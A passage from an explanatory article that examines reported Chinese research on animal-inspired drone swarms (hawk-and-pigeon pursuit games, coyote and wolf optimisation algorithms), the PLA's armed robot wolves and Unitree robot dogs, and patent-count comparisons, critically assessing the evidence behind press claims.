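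Ruan and colleagues compared their hawks with the defenders in several other published target-attacker-defender methods, and report that the hawks did better on win rate, number of captures and time. The comparison supports the claim that the hawk rules beat those methods in the scenarios the team chose.

### Dividing the pigeons among the hawks

*Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method* (Tong, Duan and Wei, 2024) replaced the table of options with a differential game, in which both sides choose their direction of flight continuously. The paper appeared in May 2024 but was submitted in March 2022, before the 2023 model came out.

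In a simple example of the mathematics, a hawk flies at 3 units per second and a pigeon at 1, and they start 20 units apart. If the pigeon flees directly away and the hawk flies straight at it, the gap closes by 2 units per second and the hawk catches the pigeon in 10 seconds. The chase is shorter if only the pigeon changes direction and longer if only the hawk does. Neither bird can therefore do better by changing direction alone, and game theorists call this pair of choices a saddle point.

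The time left under best play is the game's value. Here it is:

V = d / (3 − 1)

where d is the distance between the birds. When both play their best, V falls by exactly one second per second. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation states this kind of condition in general form. It owes the last part of its name to Rufus Isaacs, an American mathematician who worked out the theory of pursuit games in the 1950s. Tong and colleagues define a value function for their three-dimensional contest and prove that it satisfies the equation, so a saddle point exists.

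Unlike a good score in a simulation, a proof of this type covers every way the opponent might fly within the rules of the game, including ways that nobody thought to simulate. A pigeon that departs from its best strategy only helps the hawk. But the rules are still assumptions, including how fast each bird can fly and what it knows about the other.

With several birds on each side, the hawks must also decide who chases whom. Suppose hawk 1 needs 4 seconds to catch pigeon 1 and 5 seconds to catch pigeon 2, while hawk 2 needs 5 and 9 seconds. If hawk 1 chases pigeon 1, which it can catch sooner, hawk 2 needs 9 seconds to catch pigeon 2. If hawk 1 chases pigeon 2 instead, the hawks finish both chases in 5 seconds. Tong and colleagues give the hawks an optimal assignment method and report that comparisons in simulation confirmed its value.

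### Twelve drones against one intruder

A different team at Beihang used multi-agent reinforcement learning to teach its drones to hunt (Chi, Wei and colleagues, 2023, *A Bio-Inspired Decision-Making Method of UAV Swarm for Attack-Defense Confrontation*). One co-author works at the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The study draws on wolves. Field research in Yellowstone National Park had found that wolves hunting elk succeed more often as the pack grows, but only up to about four animals, beyond which some get in the way or contribute little.

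Training time grows exponentially with the number of drones, so Chi and colleagues trained a group of four and copied the result to three groups, each with its own zone. When an enemy drone enters a zone, the group there attacks, and the other groups move to stay between the enemy and the base. The attacking drones choose from nine actions, which include approaching, circling at a distance, alternating between attack and retreat, and Reynolds's three flocking rules.

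The enemy is a single drone that follows a fixed formula and does not learn. The formula draws it toward the base and away from the defending drones. The defenders win if four of them have it within range at the same time, a rule the researchers chose because one attack might fail. The defenders lose if the enemy gets close enough to detect the base.

| Enemy's maximum acceleration, relative to the defenders' | Success with 4 drones | Success with 12 drones |
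|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 97% | 100% |
| 2 times | 88% | 96% |
| 2.5 times | 50% | 91% |
| 3 times | 2% | 53% |

In this model an aircraft's top speed is proportional to its maximum acceleration, so the 91% figure is for an enemy that is also 2.5 times as fast as the defenders. That speed makes the test demanding, but the defenders have an easier task because they outnumber the enemy twelve to one.

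Chi and colleagues credit grouping for the better results with 12 drones than with 4. But they didn't test 12 drones in a single group, so the improvement could have come from the larger number of drones. The benefit of the wolf-like actions is also uncertain. Drones with these actions reached a 97% success rate in training, against 89% for drones that could only move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. But the "approach" action lets a drone fly at the enemy from any angle, so some of the 8-point difference may come from better steering. A comparison with drones that could move in more than four directions would have tested this.

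The authors acknowledge other limits in the simulation, which treats the drones as points on a flat plane that receive information about one another without delay. They list a more accurate model of the aircraft and a real flight as future work.

### What do the 5.3 seconds measure?

The Wall Street Journal reported that five pigeons were destroyed in 5.3 seconds but gave few details. The tactics match those in the 2023 paper, but the paper's abstract doesn't include the five-against-five contest or the 5.3 seconds, so there is no good reason to attribute the result to that paper.

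Searches in English and Chinese don't turn up the patent that the Journal dated to April 2024. It's also unclear whether the document is a granted patent or a published application. Inbox.lv writes that the research "earned" a patent, which suggests that the patent office approved it then. BGR writes "first patented", which could also mean that an application was published then. If the patent was approved in April 2024, the application could be several years older.

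*Near-ground target grabbing planning method for unmanned aerial vehicle with arm* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a patent application for a drone that snatches objects as a hawk does. Its fourth claim begins by referring to a method for controlling a fight between drone groups "based on the eagle pigeon game", which is unrelated to the rest of the document. The inventors probably reused text from another application and forgot to change the opening. That text could have come from the missing patent, but it could also have come from the January 2021 application, which has a very similar title.

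Even if the Journal's account is exact, the 5.3-second figure is hard to interpret without the drones' speeds and the starting distance between the two sides. It could reflect skilful pursuit or just a short distance to cover. Two drones flying head-on at 20 metres per second each would close a gap of 212 metres in 5.3 seconds. At 100 metres per second each, they would close more than a kilometre.

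Chi and colleagues describe one contest in which the defenders needed 47.1 seconds, about nine times as long as the hawks. But Chi's drones can't exceed 1 metre per second. If every movement had happened 20 times as fast, the same tactics would have succeeded in 2.4 seconds. Neither figure shows that one team's drones hunt better.

The outcome also depends on what counts as a kill. In the example with the target at zero, the defender met the attacker after 3.75 seconds. With the same flying, it would succeed after 3.14 seconds if it only had to come within 1 unit. A stricter rule makes kills harder. Under Chi's rule, which requires four drones in range at once, five hawks could attack only one pigeon at a time unless the pigeons bunched together.

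Chi's team made the enemy faster, but *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026), which simulates six defenders against ten attackers, gives the defenders at least 3.5 times the attackers' speed. Either choice may be reasonable for a particular pair of aircraft, but readers need to know which side is faster before comparing scores.

The 5.3 seconds also measure time inside the simulated battle, so they don't show how long the computer took to work out the moves or whether a small processor on a drone could have kept up.

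Duan's group designed both the hawks and the pigeons, so a perfect score could mean that the hawks are good or that the pigeons are easy prey. The group has no reason to make its pigeons as dangerous as possible. A more convincing test would have another team write the pigeons' rules and offer that team a prize if its pigeons got through.

It would also need many contests, as in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026). Allen, who works at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, ran many simulated battles with random variations to compare two ways of assigning and guiding defenders. The simpler method plans the defenders' moves as if the intruders wouldn't respond, while the game-theoretic method treats the intruders as rational opponents. Against intruders that could evade, the game-theoretic method stopped every intruder in 96.8% of the battles, compared with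 94.6% for the simpler one. Allen also ran matched trials of both methods and calculated a 99.9% probability that the game-theoretic method is better in this scenario.

The difference of 2.2 points is far less dramatic than five kills in 5.3 seconds, but it was reported with a failure rate, as an intruder still got through in about one battle in 31. The accounts of the Beihang contest include no failure rate, so readers can't tell whether the hawks won every time or whether someone picked the best run.

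### Sensing, lost messages and unfamiliar opponents

The abstracts of the hawk-and-pigeon papers do not mention faulty sensors, lost messages or an opponent from outside the group. The 2018 outdoor flights involved real sensors and wind, but Duan's team described them only as a success. In Chi's simulation, each drone has perfect knowledge of the enemy's relative position and velocity, and of the relative positions of the base and its three partners.

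Hawk tactics depend heavily on good sensing, because a defender has to identify the most vulnerable attacker before it can target it. If two hawks misjudge the pigeons' positions by a few metres, they may chase the same bird and let another through. *A Review of the Research on UAV Swarm Confrontation under Incomplete Information*, a Chinese survey, divides a battle between swarms into four steps: assessing the situation, inferring what the enemy intends, planning tasks and choosing manoeuvres. The hawk-and-pigeon models mostly cover the last two. The survey lists handling incomplete information among the field's unsolved problems.

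Lost messages might disrupt the drones in the 2023 model less than a swarm with a central commander, because each drone decides for itself. But each drone still needs to know where its partners are, and Chi's drones always know this.

A small experiment with real machines shows how much simpler the task becomes when a team accounts for these problems. In *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (2026), three drones protected a ground vehicle without satellite positioning or messages. A person drove the vehicle at no more than 0.36 metres per second. One attacking drone flew towards it, changing height at random by up to 30 centimetres to imitate evasion. The defenders had to detect the attacker, fly to it, surround it and close in until they collided with it. The experiment was much simpler than a five-against-five contest, but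 it included real sensing errors.

The saddle-point proof offers some protection against unfamiliar opponents, since it covers any manoeuvre that the rules of the game allow. It doesn't cover an enemy that breaks those rules, for example by flying faster than the model assumes. Chi's study comes closest to testing such an enemy. The team trained its drones against an enemy with 1.5 times their acceleration, then tested them against faster ones that still followed the same formula. The success rate of a single group fell from 97% to 2%. *Bio-Inspired Swarm Confrontation Algorithm for Complex Hilly Terrains* describes another learned method, whose designers varied the invaders' direction and speed and examined which starting positions still allowed a defence.

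An enemy with a different plan is a harder case. At least some engineers in China are working on it, since a Chinese patent application, *Second-order damping aircraft attack and defense game method*, addresses opponents whose strategy is unknown. The obvious way to test the hawks is to keep their rules fixed and replace the pigeons with attackers that scatter, send decoys or wait.

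## What do coyotes and wolves contribute to the software?

The headline of the Journal's article mentions coyotes and hawks, but the freely available accounts of the article only list coyotes with ants, sheep and whales as models for algorithms. The subheading mentions robots that chase, which can suggest a coyote in pursuit. BGR interpreted it that way, writing that researchers had turned to hawks, wolves and coyotes to teach drones how to hunt and evade.

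No Chinese paper or patent in the open literature appears to copy the way a coyote chases prey, but Chinese engineers have worked on using the coyote optimization algorithm (COA) to plan drone routes. COA is a metaheuristic search method loosely modelled on social life in coyote packs. Other well-known search methods are named after ants and whales, so the article's list of animals probably refers to such methods. In that case, "learning from coyotes" means that a computer used a procedure named after coyotes to search for a good set of numbers.

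### Inside the coyote algorithm

COA began in civilian engineering. Juliano Pierezan and Leandro dos Santos Coelho, two Brazilian engineers, presented it at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in July 2018, according to the algorithm's GitHub page. Pierezan's doctoral thesis, *New nature-inspired metaheuristics*, applied a version of it to the operation of a gas turbine at a Brazilian power station. *Advances in coyote optimization algorithm* (2023) reviews mostly civilian engineering uses, such as power grids, wireless networks and dividing images into regions.

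A "coyote", like a pigeon in pigeon-inspired optimization, is a candidate answer, such as a drone route written as a list of numbers. The program scatters the coyotes at random, divides them into packs and scores each coyote. In each pack, it then finds the alpha, which is the coyote with the best score, and the "social tendency", which is a list of the median values for each number across the pack.

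Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective coyote optimization algorithm based on hybrid elite framework*, give the rule for moving a coyote. In simpler notation it is:

new x = x + r₁ · (alpha − a) + r₂ · (median − b)

Here x is the coyote's current position, a and b are two coyotes picked at random from the same pack, and r₁ and r₂ are weights between 0 and 1. The coyote moves only if the new position has a better score.

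Suppose a route depends on a single number, the distance in kilometres from a bridge to the drone's river crossing. The best crossing is at 10, but the program isn't given that number. Each crossing's score is its squared distance from 10, so lower is better. A pack has coyotes at 2, 5, 6, 9 and 18. The alpha is at 9 and the median is 6.

To update the coyote at 5, the program picks the coyotes at 6 and 2 as a and b, and draws weights of 0.5 and 0.25:

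new x = 5 + 0.5 · (9 − 6) + 0.25 · (6 − 2) = 7.5

The score improves from 25 to 6.25, so the coyote moves. If *a* had been the coyote at 18, the formula would have given 5 − 4.5 + 1 = 1.5, which scores about 72, and the coyote would have stayed at 5.

The formula moves each coyote according to the gap between the alpha and another coyote picked at random, rather than its own gap from the alpha. Averaged over the random picks, every member of the pack therefore gets the same push, wherever it is. The pack gathers around good answers because the program rejects moves that make a score worse.

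After the moves, each pack produces a pup, which takes some numbers from two parents and some at random. According to Roeva, Zoteva and Vassilev (2022) in *Generalized Net Model of Coyote Optimization Algorithm*, the oldest coyote in the pack that scores worse than the pup then dies. If none scores worse, the pup dies. A coyote can also swap places with one from another pack, with a probability of 0.005 times the square of the pack's size. That is 12.5% in a pack of five and 98% in a pack of 14. It would exceed 100% in a pack of 15, which is presumably why packs must be smaller than that.

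The published formula for births doesn't seem to match its description. For a route with ten numbers, the "scatter" probability is 10% and the "association" probability is 45%. Zhu and colleagues write that association has the same effect on both parents, which suggests that each parent supplies 45% of the pup's numbers and chance supplies 10%. But apart from one number reserved for each parent, the printed formula takes 10% from one parent, 45% from the other and 45% at random. This makes pups mostly a way of trying new places, whereas equal shares from the parents would make them a mixture of known answers.

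### Is there any hunting in it?

According to Zhu and colleagues, the algorithm focuses on coyotes' social structure and the way they share experience. None of these steps involves a chase. The algorithm only approximates coyotes' social life. Roeva and colleagues call it "loosely based" on coyotes, and note that it has no second alpha and keeps the number of coyotes in a pack fixed.

A technical survey, like some journalists, has mistaken the name of the coyote optimization algorithm (COA) for a description of how it works. *Evolutionary Computation, Optimization and Learning Algorithms for Data Science* (2019) explains COA as based on how coyotes approach and catch prey, but the steps it lists are about alphas, social tendencies, births and moves between packs. The step closest to hunting is updating a "food source", which means keeping a better answer.

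Much of COA also has older equivalents. Genetic algorithms already produced offspring by mixing two parents, and since the 1980s some have kept candidates in separate groups that occasionally exchange members. Pierezan and Coelho's combination of these methods may be new and useful, but an engineer could describe all of it without mentioning coyotes, so the animal contributes only a name to drone software.

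### How well does it search?

In *Illuminating the EC-bestiary*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University in the Netherlands, Van der Spoel (2024) independently tested COA on 24 standard test functions with between 2 and 50 variables. With 2 or 5 variables, COA beat a version of CMA-ES, a well-established method that researchers often use as a benchmark. This advantage disappeared as the number of variables grew. With 40 variables, COA started out worse than random guessing before it recovered, and its overall progress was similar to that of particle swarm optimization. It still did very well on two of the hardest functions.

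The trouble with many variables matters for drones, because even one drone's route with 20 waypoints in three dimensions has 60 numbers to choose. Van der Spoel averaged only five runs for each result, though. He also had to settle some details himself, because the original paper didn't explain how a coyote leaving one pack chooses another, or whether the program should draw the random weights once or afresh for each coyote. Zhu and colleagues use yet another version, in which one of the weights shrinks steadily to zero, so two teams that report results for "COA" may have run somewhat different programs.

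The Chinese drone paper is Chen and Meng (2022), in *UAV offline path planning based on self-adaptive coyote optimization algorithm*. "Offline" means that the computer plans the route before the flight. They compared their self-adaptive version with the original COA, particle swarm optimization, a genetic algorithm and the grey wolf optimizer on 30 standard test functions. These are some of the average errors, where lower is better:

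| Test function | Self-adaptive COA | Original COA | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.000000000002 | 5.9 million |
| 2 | 232,992 | 70,013 | 4,362 |
| 3 | 263,049 | 86,812 | 5,159 |
| 10 | 121 | 8,927 | 2,246 |
| 11 | 15.2 | 15.5 | 84.3 |
| 12 | 2,047 | 476 | 1.3 million |

Across the table's 30 functions, the self-adaptive version did better than the original on 25, tied on one and did worse on four. The loss on function 1 has no practical meaning, because both errors are so close to zero. The losses on functions 2, 3 and 12 are more serious, since the self-adaptive version's errors are three to four times as large as the original's. Particle swarm optimization easily beat both coyote algorithms on functions 2 and 3.

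Chen and Meng summarise this with average ranks of 1.30 for the new version and 2.13 for the original. Several of the printed ranks don't match the errors beside them. On function 2, for example, the new version had the largest error of the five methods but is listed fourth. Recalculating the ranks from the errors gives averages of 1.40 and 2.27, so the mistakes don't change the order. Ranks also don't show the size of an improvement, so the tiny gain on function 11 counts as much as the enormous one on function 10.

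The table is decent evidence that self-adaptation improves COA as a general search method, but much weaker evidence about drones, because the test functions contain no hills, wind or fuel limits. Comparing finished routes would be a better test.

Scores from different papers are also hard to combine. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Coyote Optimization Algorithm With Grey Wolf Optimizer*, used test functions from the same 2017 collection. On the first function, the original COA had an average error of 1,210 in their tests and practically zero in Chen and Meng's. The teams may have used different numbers of variables, different amounts of computation or different versions of the program. Zhang's team, from Henan Normal University in China, found the original slow and inefficient on complex problems and combined it with the grey wolf optimizer. They then used the hybrid for a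 task unrelated to weapons, sorting data about wines, irises and heart patients into groups. The original COA came last of six methods on all seven data sets.

### Wolves that hunt for numbers

Unlike COA, the grey wolf optimizer is presented as imitating a hunt. In *Grey Wolf Optimizer*, Mirjalili, Mirjalili and Lewis (2014) gave it a hierarchy of alpha, beta, delta and omega wolves, and three stages: searching for prey, encircling it and attacking it. The wolves are again candidate answers. *Epigenetic opportunities for Evolutionary Computation* (2021) explains that the three best found so far become the alpha, beta and delta, and the rest are omegas, which move according to the leaders' positions.

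For each leader, at position L, the program calculates a point for an omega at x:

L − A · |C · L − x|

A and C are partly random numbers, and the omega moves to the average of its three points. Say the leaders are at 9, 8 and 6, the omega is at 2, and C is 1. If A is 0.5 for every leader, the three points are 5.5, 5 and 4, and the omega moves closer to the leaders, to about 4.8. This is called "attacking". If A is 1.5, the points are −1.5, −1 and 0, and the omega moves away, to about −0.8, which is called "searching". The prey is the best answer, which doesn't move.

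Modelling the search on hunting doesn't seem to improve it. In Chen and Meng's table, the grey wolf optimizer had the largest error of the five methods on 24 of the 30 functions, and it did much worse than a coyote algorithm that doesn't model hunting.

Chinese engineers have applied a related method, the wolf pack algorithm, to several drone problems. Lu, Ma and Wang (2021) at Beihang used it to decide which drone should do which job in *Multi-population parallel wolf pack algorithm for task assignment of UAV swarm*. Each wolf in their program represents a complete list of assignments. Their version divides the wolves into smaller groups that search in parallel, and gives the best wolves extra rounds of improvement. The team reported better performance in simulations with 8, 30 and 150 variables. Chen, Xue and Ye (2022) took a similar approach to dividing targets among combat aircraft in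 *Research on Multi-Aircraft Cooperative Target Assignment Based on Improved Wolves Algorithm*. They work at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, another of the Seven Sons.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Northwestern Polytechnical University designed a method to keep a drone swarm's radio network connected as the drones move. They define an "equivalent distance" between two drones, which combines their positions with the state of their radio equipment, so neighbours could count as far apart if the link between them is poor. An improved wolf pack algorithm then looks for the shortest path for messages. The team tested the method in simulation and on physical equipment, whereas most research on animal-inspired combat lacks physical tests. The method would not make a swarm fly more like a wolf pack. In all these projects, the wolf-inspired part is a search rule that could be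 replaced with a different one.

### Wolves that surround a target

Haibin Duan's group at Beihang has also drawn on how wolves hunt. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Unmanned aerial systems coordinate target allocation based on wolf behaviors*, cite a biological study by Muro and colleagues, which found that simple rules could reproduce a wolf pack's hunt in a computer model. Each simulated wolf approaches the prey until it reaches a safe distance, then moves away from other wolves that are also close to the prey. The wolves spread out into a ring without a plan, a leader or any signals between them. Engineers like these rules, as they like flocking rules, because a drone could follow them with little information.

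Beihang University's patent document *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster air combat method based on wolf roundup behavior* (2019), which lists Duan first among its inventors, applies the idea of a ring to air combat. The software estimates the threat each side poses to the other and uses a procedure modelled on wolves to work out how the drones should be linked in an encirclement. It then converts the result into a formation and steers the drones into place. Here a wolf does correspond to a drone, and the hunt determines where the drone flies.

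The inventors illustrate the method with a simulated fight between seven drones and three targets. The drones try to form a ring with a radius of 50 metres. A target can detect any drone within 60 metres and then moves away from it according to a formula. This is a better test than one with stationary targets, but the targets start to flee only when a drone is 10 metres from its place in the ring, and they are outnumbered. According to the inventors, the method lowers the risk to the attackers and gives a high probability of destroying the target. The simulation didn't test either claim against targets that can detect drones from a kilometre away.

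To surround a target, drones also need to know where it is. In a paper on encirclement modelled on the spacing of hunting wolves, Zhang, Duan and Fan object that many existing methods require every drone to sense the target perfectly. They argue that in practice drones see only a limited distance, interference affects their signals, and the radio links may not connect the whole swarm. This problem is closer to real combat than the one in the patent. Wolves are a sensible model for solving it because a wolf at the back of the pack can follow its neighbours without seeing the prey.

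### From pack roles to tasks

The hierarchy and cooperative hunting of grey wolves also inspired a method for allocating tasks in a drone swarm, which Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) present in *Unmanned aerial vehicle swarm dynamic mission planning*. China's science ministry supported the project through its national AI programme.

Broadly, a task takes the place of the prey, and a drone's role depends on what it can contribute to the task. These roles can keep too many drones from going to the same task. In a hypothetical case, tasks A and B need two drones each, and three of the four available drones are closer to A. If every drone goes to the nearest task, A gets three drones and B gets only one. If each task has a lead drone that accepts helpers only until the group is large enough, the third drone to reach A is sent on to B. The groups can form again in the same way when a drone drops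 out or a new task appears.

Peng and colleagues varied the numbers of drones and tasks in simulation, and report clear advantages in balancing resources and in effectiveness. Dividing roles borrows more from wolves than a search rule does, because the division remains in the swarm's behaviour after the calculation ends. But it isn't unique to wolves. Roboticists have long allocated jobs by auction, in which each machine bids according to its distance from a job or its spare capacity, and the best bidders win. An auction that stops when a task has enough drones would solve the example equally well.

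## What can China's military robot dogs do?

China's "robot wolves" have legs modelled on an animal's, but no public source connects them with the wolf-pack algorithms from Beihang and other universities. Only some versions carry weapons. The wolves are heavier than most of the robot dogs that Chinese companies sell to civilians, although the PLA has put guns on the lighter dogs too.

### The robots in the parade

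The robot wolves that the PLA showed in Beijing in September 2025 weigh about 70 kilograms each, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. They had already appeared at the 2024 airshow in Zhuhai. China South Industries Group developed them, according to Global Times' *China's military robo-wolves unveiled at Airshow China 2024* (2024).

Later accounts differ on who makes the robot wolves. Kharon, an American company that researches sanctions and business risk, traces them to Wuba Intelligent Technology, a subsidiary of China South Industries' Automation Research Institute. *China's robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026), a China Daily article republished by Asia News Network, credits an Automation Research Institute that belongs to China North Industries Group (Norinco), another state-owned arms maker. This is probably the same institute under a new owner, but neither account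 explains the difference.

The China Daily article has the fullest specifications, which come from Zeng Kan, the project manager, who was promoting the robots to foreign buyers. He described three models: Yuxue for attack, Anying for scouting and Jidi for carrying supplies. The robots can carry 25 kilograms, reach 15 kilometres per hour and climb steps 30 centimetres high. A battery lasts at least two hours, and soldiers can swap it quickly. The weapons include automatic rifles, grenade launchers and very small missiles, with a range of hundreds of metres. The Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, reported that the wolf in the parade could carry 20 kilograms and operate for about 2.5 hours.

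Once a robot dog has its mission, it maps the area, plans a route and avoids obstacles by itself, according to Asia News Network. When it locks on to a target, it sends the information to a human controller and waits for permission to fire. Kharon reports that state broadcaster CCTV also said in March 2026 that the newest version can identify and aim at targets, but a person decides whether to strike.

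### Two and a half years of drills

In May 2024 the PLA took two robot dogs to Golden Dragon, an annual exercise with Cambodia. One weighed about 15 kilograms and the other about 50, according to the defence publisher Janes. The smaller one could send live video to command posts. CCTV's footage showed a robot dog in a mock urban assault, and a soldier told the broadcaster that it could replace people in reconnaissance and strikes.

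Since then the robots have appeared in larger exercises. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026) collects reports of them from the Western Theatre Command, the part of the PLA that faces India. In July 2025 a brigade there practised an attack with robot wolves, drones, tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. Militarnyi's *Chinese Military Tested Robotic Dogs in an Offensive* describes footage from the same month in which a robot dog with a rifle supported infantry at the front of an assault while soldiers made heavy use of small, cheap drones. Robot wolves took part in a beach landing exercise that October. In a December drill at more than 4,300 metres in Tibet, robot dogs scouted, cleared mines, fired weapons and brought up medical supplies.

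Street fighting became a regular theme in 2026. In March, CCTV broadcast an urban drill with the robot wolves. In July, the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal described a practice assault on a town in which drones and ground robots crossed the dangerous stretches before the infantry.

Younten's table of evidence does not fully support his conclusion that the robots are now "standing doctrine" across the Western Theatre Command. Its nine entries cover four large formations and include a media report about plans, a demonstration for Nepali soldiers and an equipment trial. They show that each formation has had robots for at least one exercise, but not how many robots it owns or whether ordinary units keep them.

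Younten's account of the equipment trial makes a stronger claim than the Chinese report he cites. He describes a robot that carried an "acoustic weapon" to drive hidden enemies into the open. The report's headline puts a question mark after "directional sonic weapon" and describes a robot wolf with a big loudspeaker that played the charge for the soldiers.

Nearly all of this footage comes from the PLA or state media, as Younten acknowledges. The German broadcaster DW found that a widely shared video of Chinese robot soldiers was made with AI.

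### Do the robots work as a pack?

Like a group of drones, a group of robots can look coordinated on television when it isn't. If three robots each search one floor of a building, the footage could look the same whether the robots divided the floors among themselves or their operators assigned them. The difference would show if one robot broke down, because only robots that coordinate among themselves would send another to finish its floor without a new order.

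Chinese accounts suggest that one operator can control several robots. Zeng said the wolves can work as a team by sharing information in real time. According to 3DTested, a technology site that relied on a South China Morning Post report, a CCTV documentary said the robots coordinate directly with one another, so one soldier can control a group. In late November 2026, as robot wolves rehearsed for the next Zhuhai airshow, CGTN's *China's 'robotic wolves' rehearse ahead of Airshow China* (2026) credited them with "modular formations", without defining the term. None of these accounts gives the number of robots that one soldier controlled, the orders the soldier gave or what the group did when it lost a member.

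In a demonstration that 24 Kanal described on December 4, 2026, a humanoid robot in body armour crouched and signalled to three robot wolves behind it that the way was clear. The site noted that this doesn't show the robot had judged the danger itself. In another scene, the humanoid copied the movements of a journalist wearing a control device. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, said the robot still needed an operator to get around obstacles.

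In November 2024 the PLA issued a tender for robot dogs that would use AI to look for threats as a group and would remove explosives, according to an October 2025 Reuters investigation republished by TechCentral. Reuters couldn't determine whether anyone had fulfilled the tender. The robot dogs in the Tibet drill a year after the tender scouted and cleared mines, but no public evidence connects them with it or shows that they divided the work themselves.

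The next step would be to combine the packs with drone swarms, as China South Industries hopes to do. The combination would be useful because drones can see over walls, while ground robots can go through a door and stay inside. Younten cites a CCTV report from August 2025 on a joint army drill of drone "swarms" and robot "wolf packs", but people with radios could have coordinated it. Stronger evidence that the machines can coordinate themselves would be a ground robot changing its route after a drone found a target, with no operator in between.

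### Unitree and the civilian robots

Several of the armed robot dogs in Chinese footage came from Unitree Robotics, a company in Hangzhou that presents itself as a civilian business. Its Go2 robot dog costs $1,600. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, a Reuters investigation (Martina, 2026), traces the design's origins to the US. In a programme funded by the US Army, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania removed heavy central gearboxes and put the motors in the legs. Heavy gearing makes it hard for a motor to detect the ground pushing back against a foot. With lighter gearing, the robot can detect that it has stepped on a stone and adjust.

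The Massachusetts Institute of Technology built on this work in its Mini Cheetah, a robot that could do backflips. Ben Katz, who helped develop it, told Reuters that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series matched the Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". The American researchers had published their findings openly, and Martina writes that Unitree did nothing underhanded. Unitree's own achievement was to mass-produce the robots, and it sold more than 18,000 four-legged models in 2025. Ghost Robotics, an American company that supplies US special forces, has shipped about 1,000 of its main model.

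In 2022 Unitree, the American company Boston Dynamics and four other robot makers pledged "not to weaponize our robots or enable others to do so". In 2024, CCTV's report from Cambodia showed Unitree's B1 model working with armed drones and soldiers. In April 2025 the PLA released a video called "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a robot with a rifle on its back hits a target and a close-up shows the Go2 logo. Kharon described both videos in a July 2025 investigation.

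It is less clear how the PLA got the robots. Unitree has said that it doesn't sell to the Chinese military, and in August 2025 it blamed third parties for all military modifications, according to ThreatBeat. It had given a similar answer about a robot dog that appeared in Russia with a rocket launcher, telling the South China Morning Post that it couldn't trace machines sold through resellers. This explanation is plausible, since US Marines mounted a rocket launcher on a Unitree robot in 2023, presumably without the company's help.

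The PLA may also have acquired Unitree's robots through universities. Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers hold licences for classified defence work. One of them, the North University of China, listed "weapon science and technology" as the purpose of its purchase. These records show that Unitree's robots reach weapons researchers, and that the company either doesn't check its customers closely or doesn't object to them, but they don't establish a sale to the PLA. Kharon wrote that it remained unclear how the army had acquired the robots. Younten cites Kharon's investigation when writing that Unitree confirmed supplying PLA units through universities, but Kharon reported no such confirmation.

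In 2026 Kharon also looked for a link between Unitree and the robot wolves. It found that Unitree had released a firefighting robot with Baweitong, a company that had signed a cooperation agreement with the wolves' maker, Wuba. Unitree and Wuba therefore share a business partner, but there is no sign that the wolves contain Unitree's parts or software.

In May 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) asked the Pentagon to consider naming Unitree a Chinese military company. The Pentagon did so in June 2026, in an update that brought its list to 188 companies, according to *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (Stan, 2026). The listing restricts the US military's future use of Unitree's technology but is not a sanction.

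### Limits in the field

A robot wolf with a two-hour battery could cover 30 kilometres at its top speed of 15 kilometres per hour, or 15 kilometres out and 15 back. It would cover less when loaded and on a hillside, and a robot waiting for an enemy would also need power for its sensors and radio. The 25-kilogram load has to include the weapon, its mount and the ammunition. The robot is useful for carrying supplies, but slow. Five litres of water for each of 30 soldiers would weigh 150 kilograms, or six full loads.

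The main advantage of legs is that they can handle difficult terrain. The robots can climb stairs, and the PLA has used robot dogs in a reconnaissance drill at 5,300 metres, where thin air exhausts soldiers. But the reports don't cover how often the robots fell, got stuck or needed rescuing.

There is even less evidence about noise and gunfire. No public account of the drills gives measurements of how far away an enemy can hear the robots, how accurately they shoot or how many hits they survive, and nobody in the drills was trying to destroy them with live fire. They can't carry much armour, since a square metre of steel six millimetres thick weighs about 47 kilograms, nearly twice a robot wolf's maximum load.

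Radio is a more basic weakness, because a robot that needs permission to fire needs a working link to the person who gives it. If an enemy jams the link, the robot may still walk its planned route, but it can't shoot unless its designers have removed the human check. This is why Younten recommends that India invest in jamming. The system in the December 2026 demonstration used optical fibre and 5G as well as ordinary radio, according to 24 Kanal. Jamming doesn't affect optical fibre, but the cable can snag or break, and 5G needs base stations that an enemy can attack.

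Soldiers may also struggle to use the robots. A 2025 RAND Corporation study, which Younten cites, found that many front-line PLA units lack the confidence and technical skill to use autonomous systems in real operations.

Muir (2025), in *China's Military Is Developing Robotic War Dogs*, writes that robot dogs are already in use in Ukraine, but Martina reports that walking robots are not yet widely deployed on any battlefield. Most of Ukraine's ground robots have wheels or tracks, and they mainly deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade reported an attack near the village of Lyptsi that used remotely operated ground robots and drones but no infantry. A tracked vehicle can carry several times a robot wolf's load and stand still without using its motors. Legs are worth their extra cost mainly on stairs, rubble and steep rock, which may be why the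 PLA so often films its robots in mock towns and on mountains.

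## What do 930 patent filings show?

To gauge the scale of China's research on swarms, the Journal counted patents. It found at least 930 Chinese filings since the start of 2022, compared with about 60 in the United States. Chinese organisations filed at least 10 of those 60, according to Inbox.lv.

That is a ratio of 15.5 to one, or almost 19 to one without the 10 Chinese filings in the American total.

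### Do the two counts match?

None of the freely available accounts of the article gives the search terms, the database or the rule for sorting applicants, and any of these could change the totals a lot.

Engineers often use "swarm intelligence" to include optimization methods such as particle swarm optimization and pigeon-inspired optimization. A patent search for the phrase could therefore return filings on scheduling a radar or routing a single aircraft. A search in English could also miss real swarms, because American patent lawyers like broad wording such as "a plurality of unmanned vehicles". Chinese applicants tend to put the Chinese word for "cluster" in the title, as Beihang did with its hawk-and-pigeon application.

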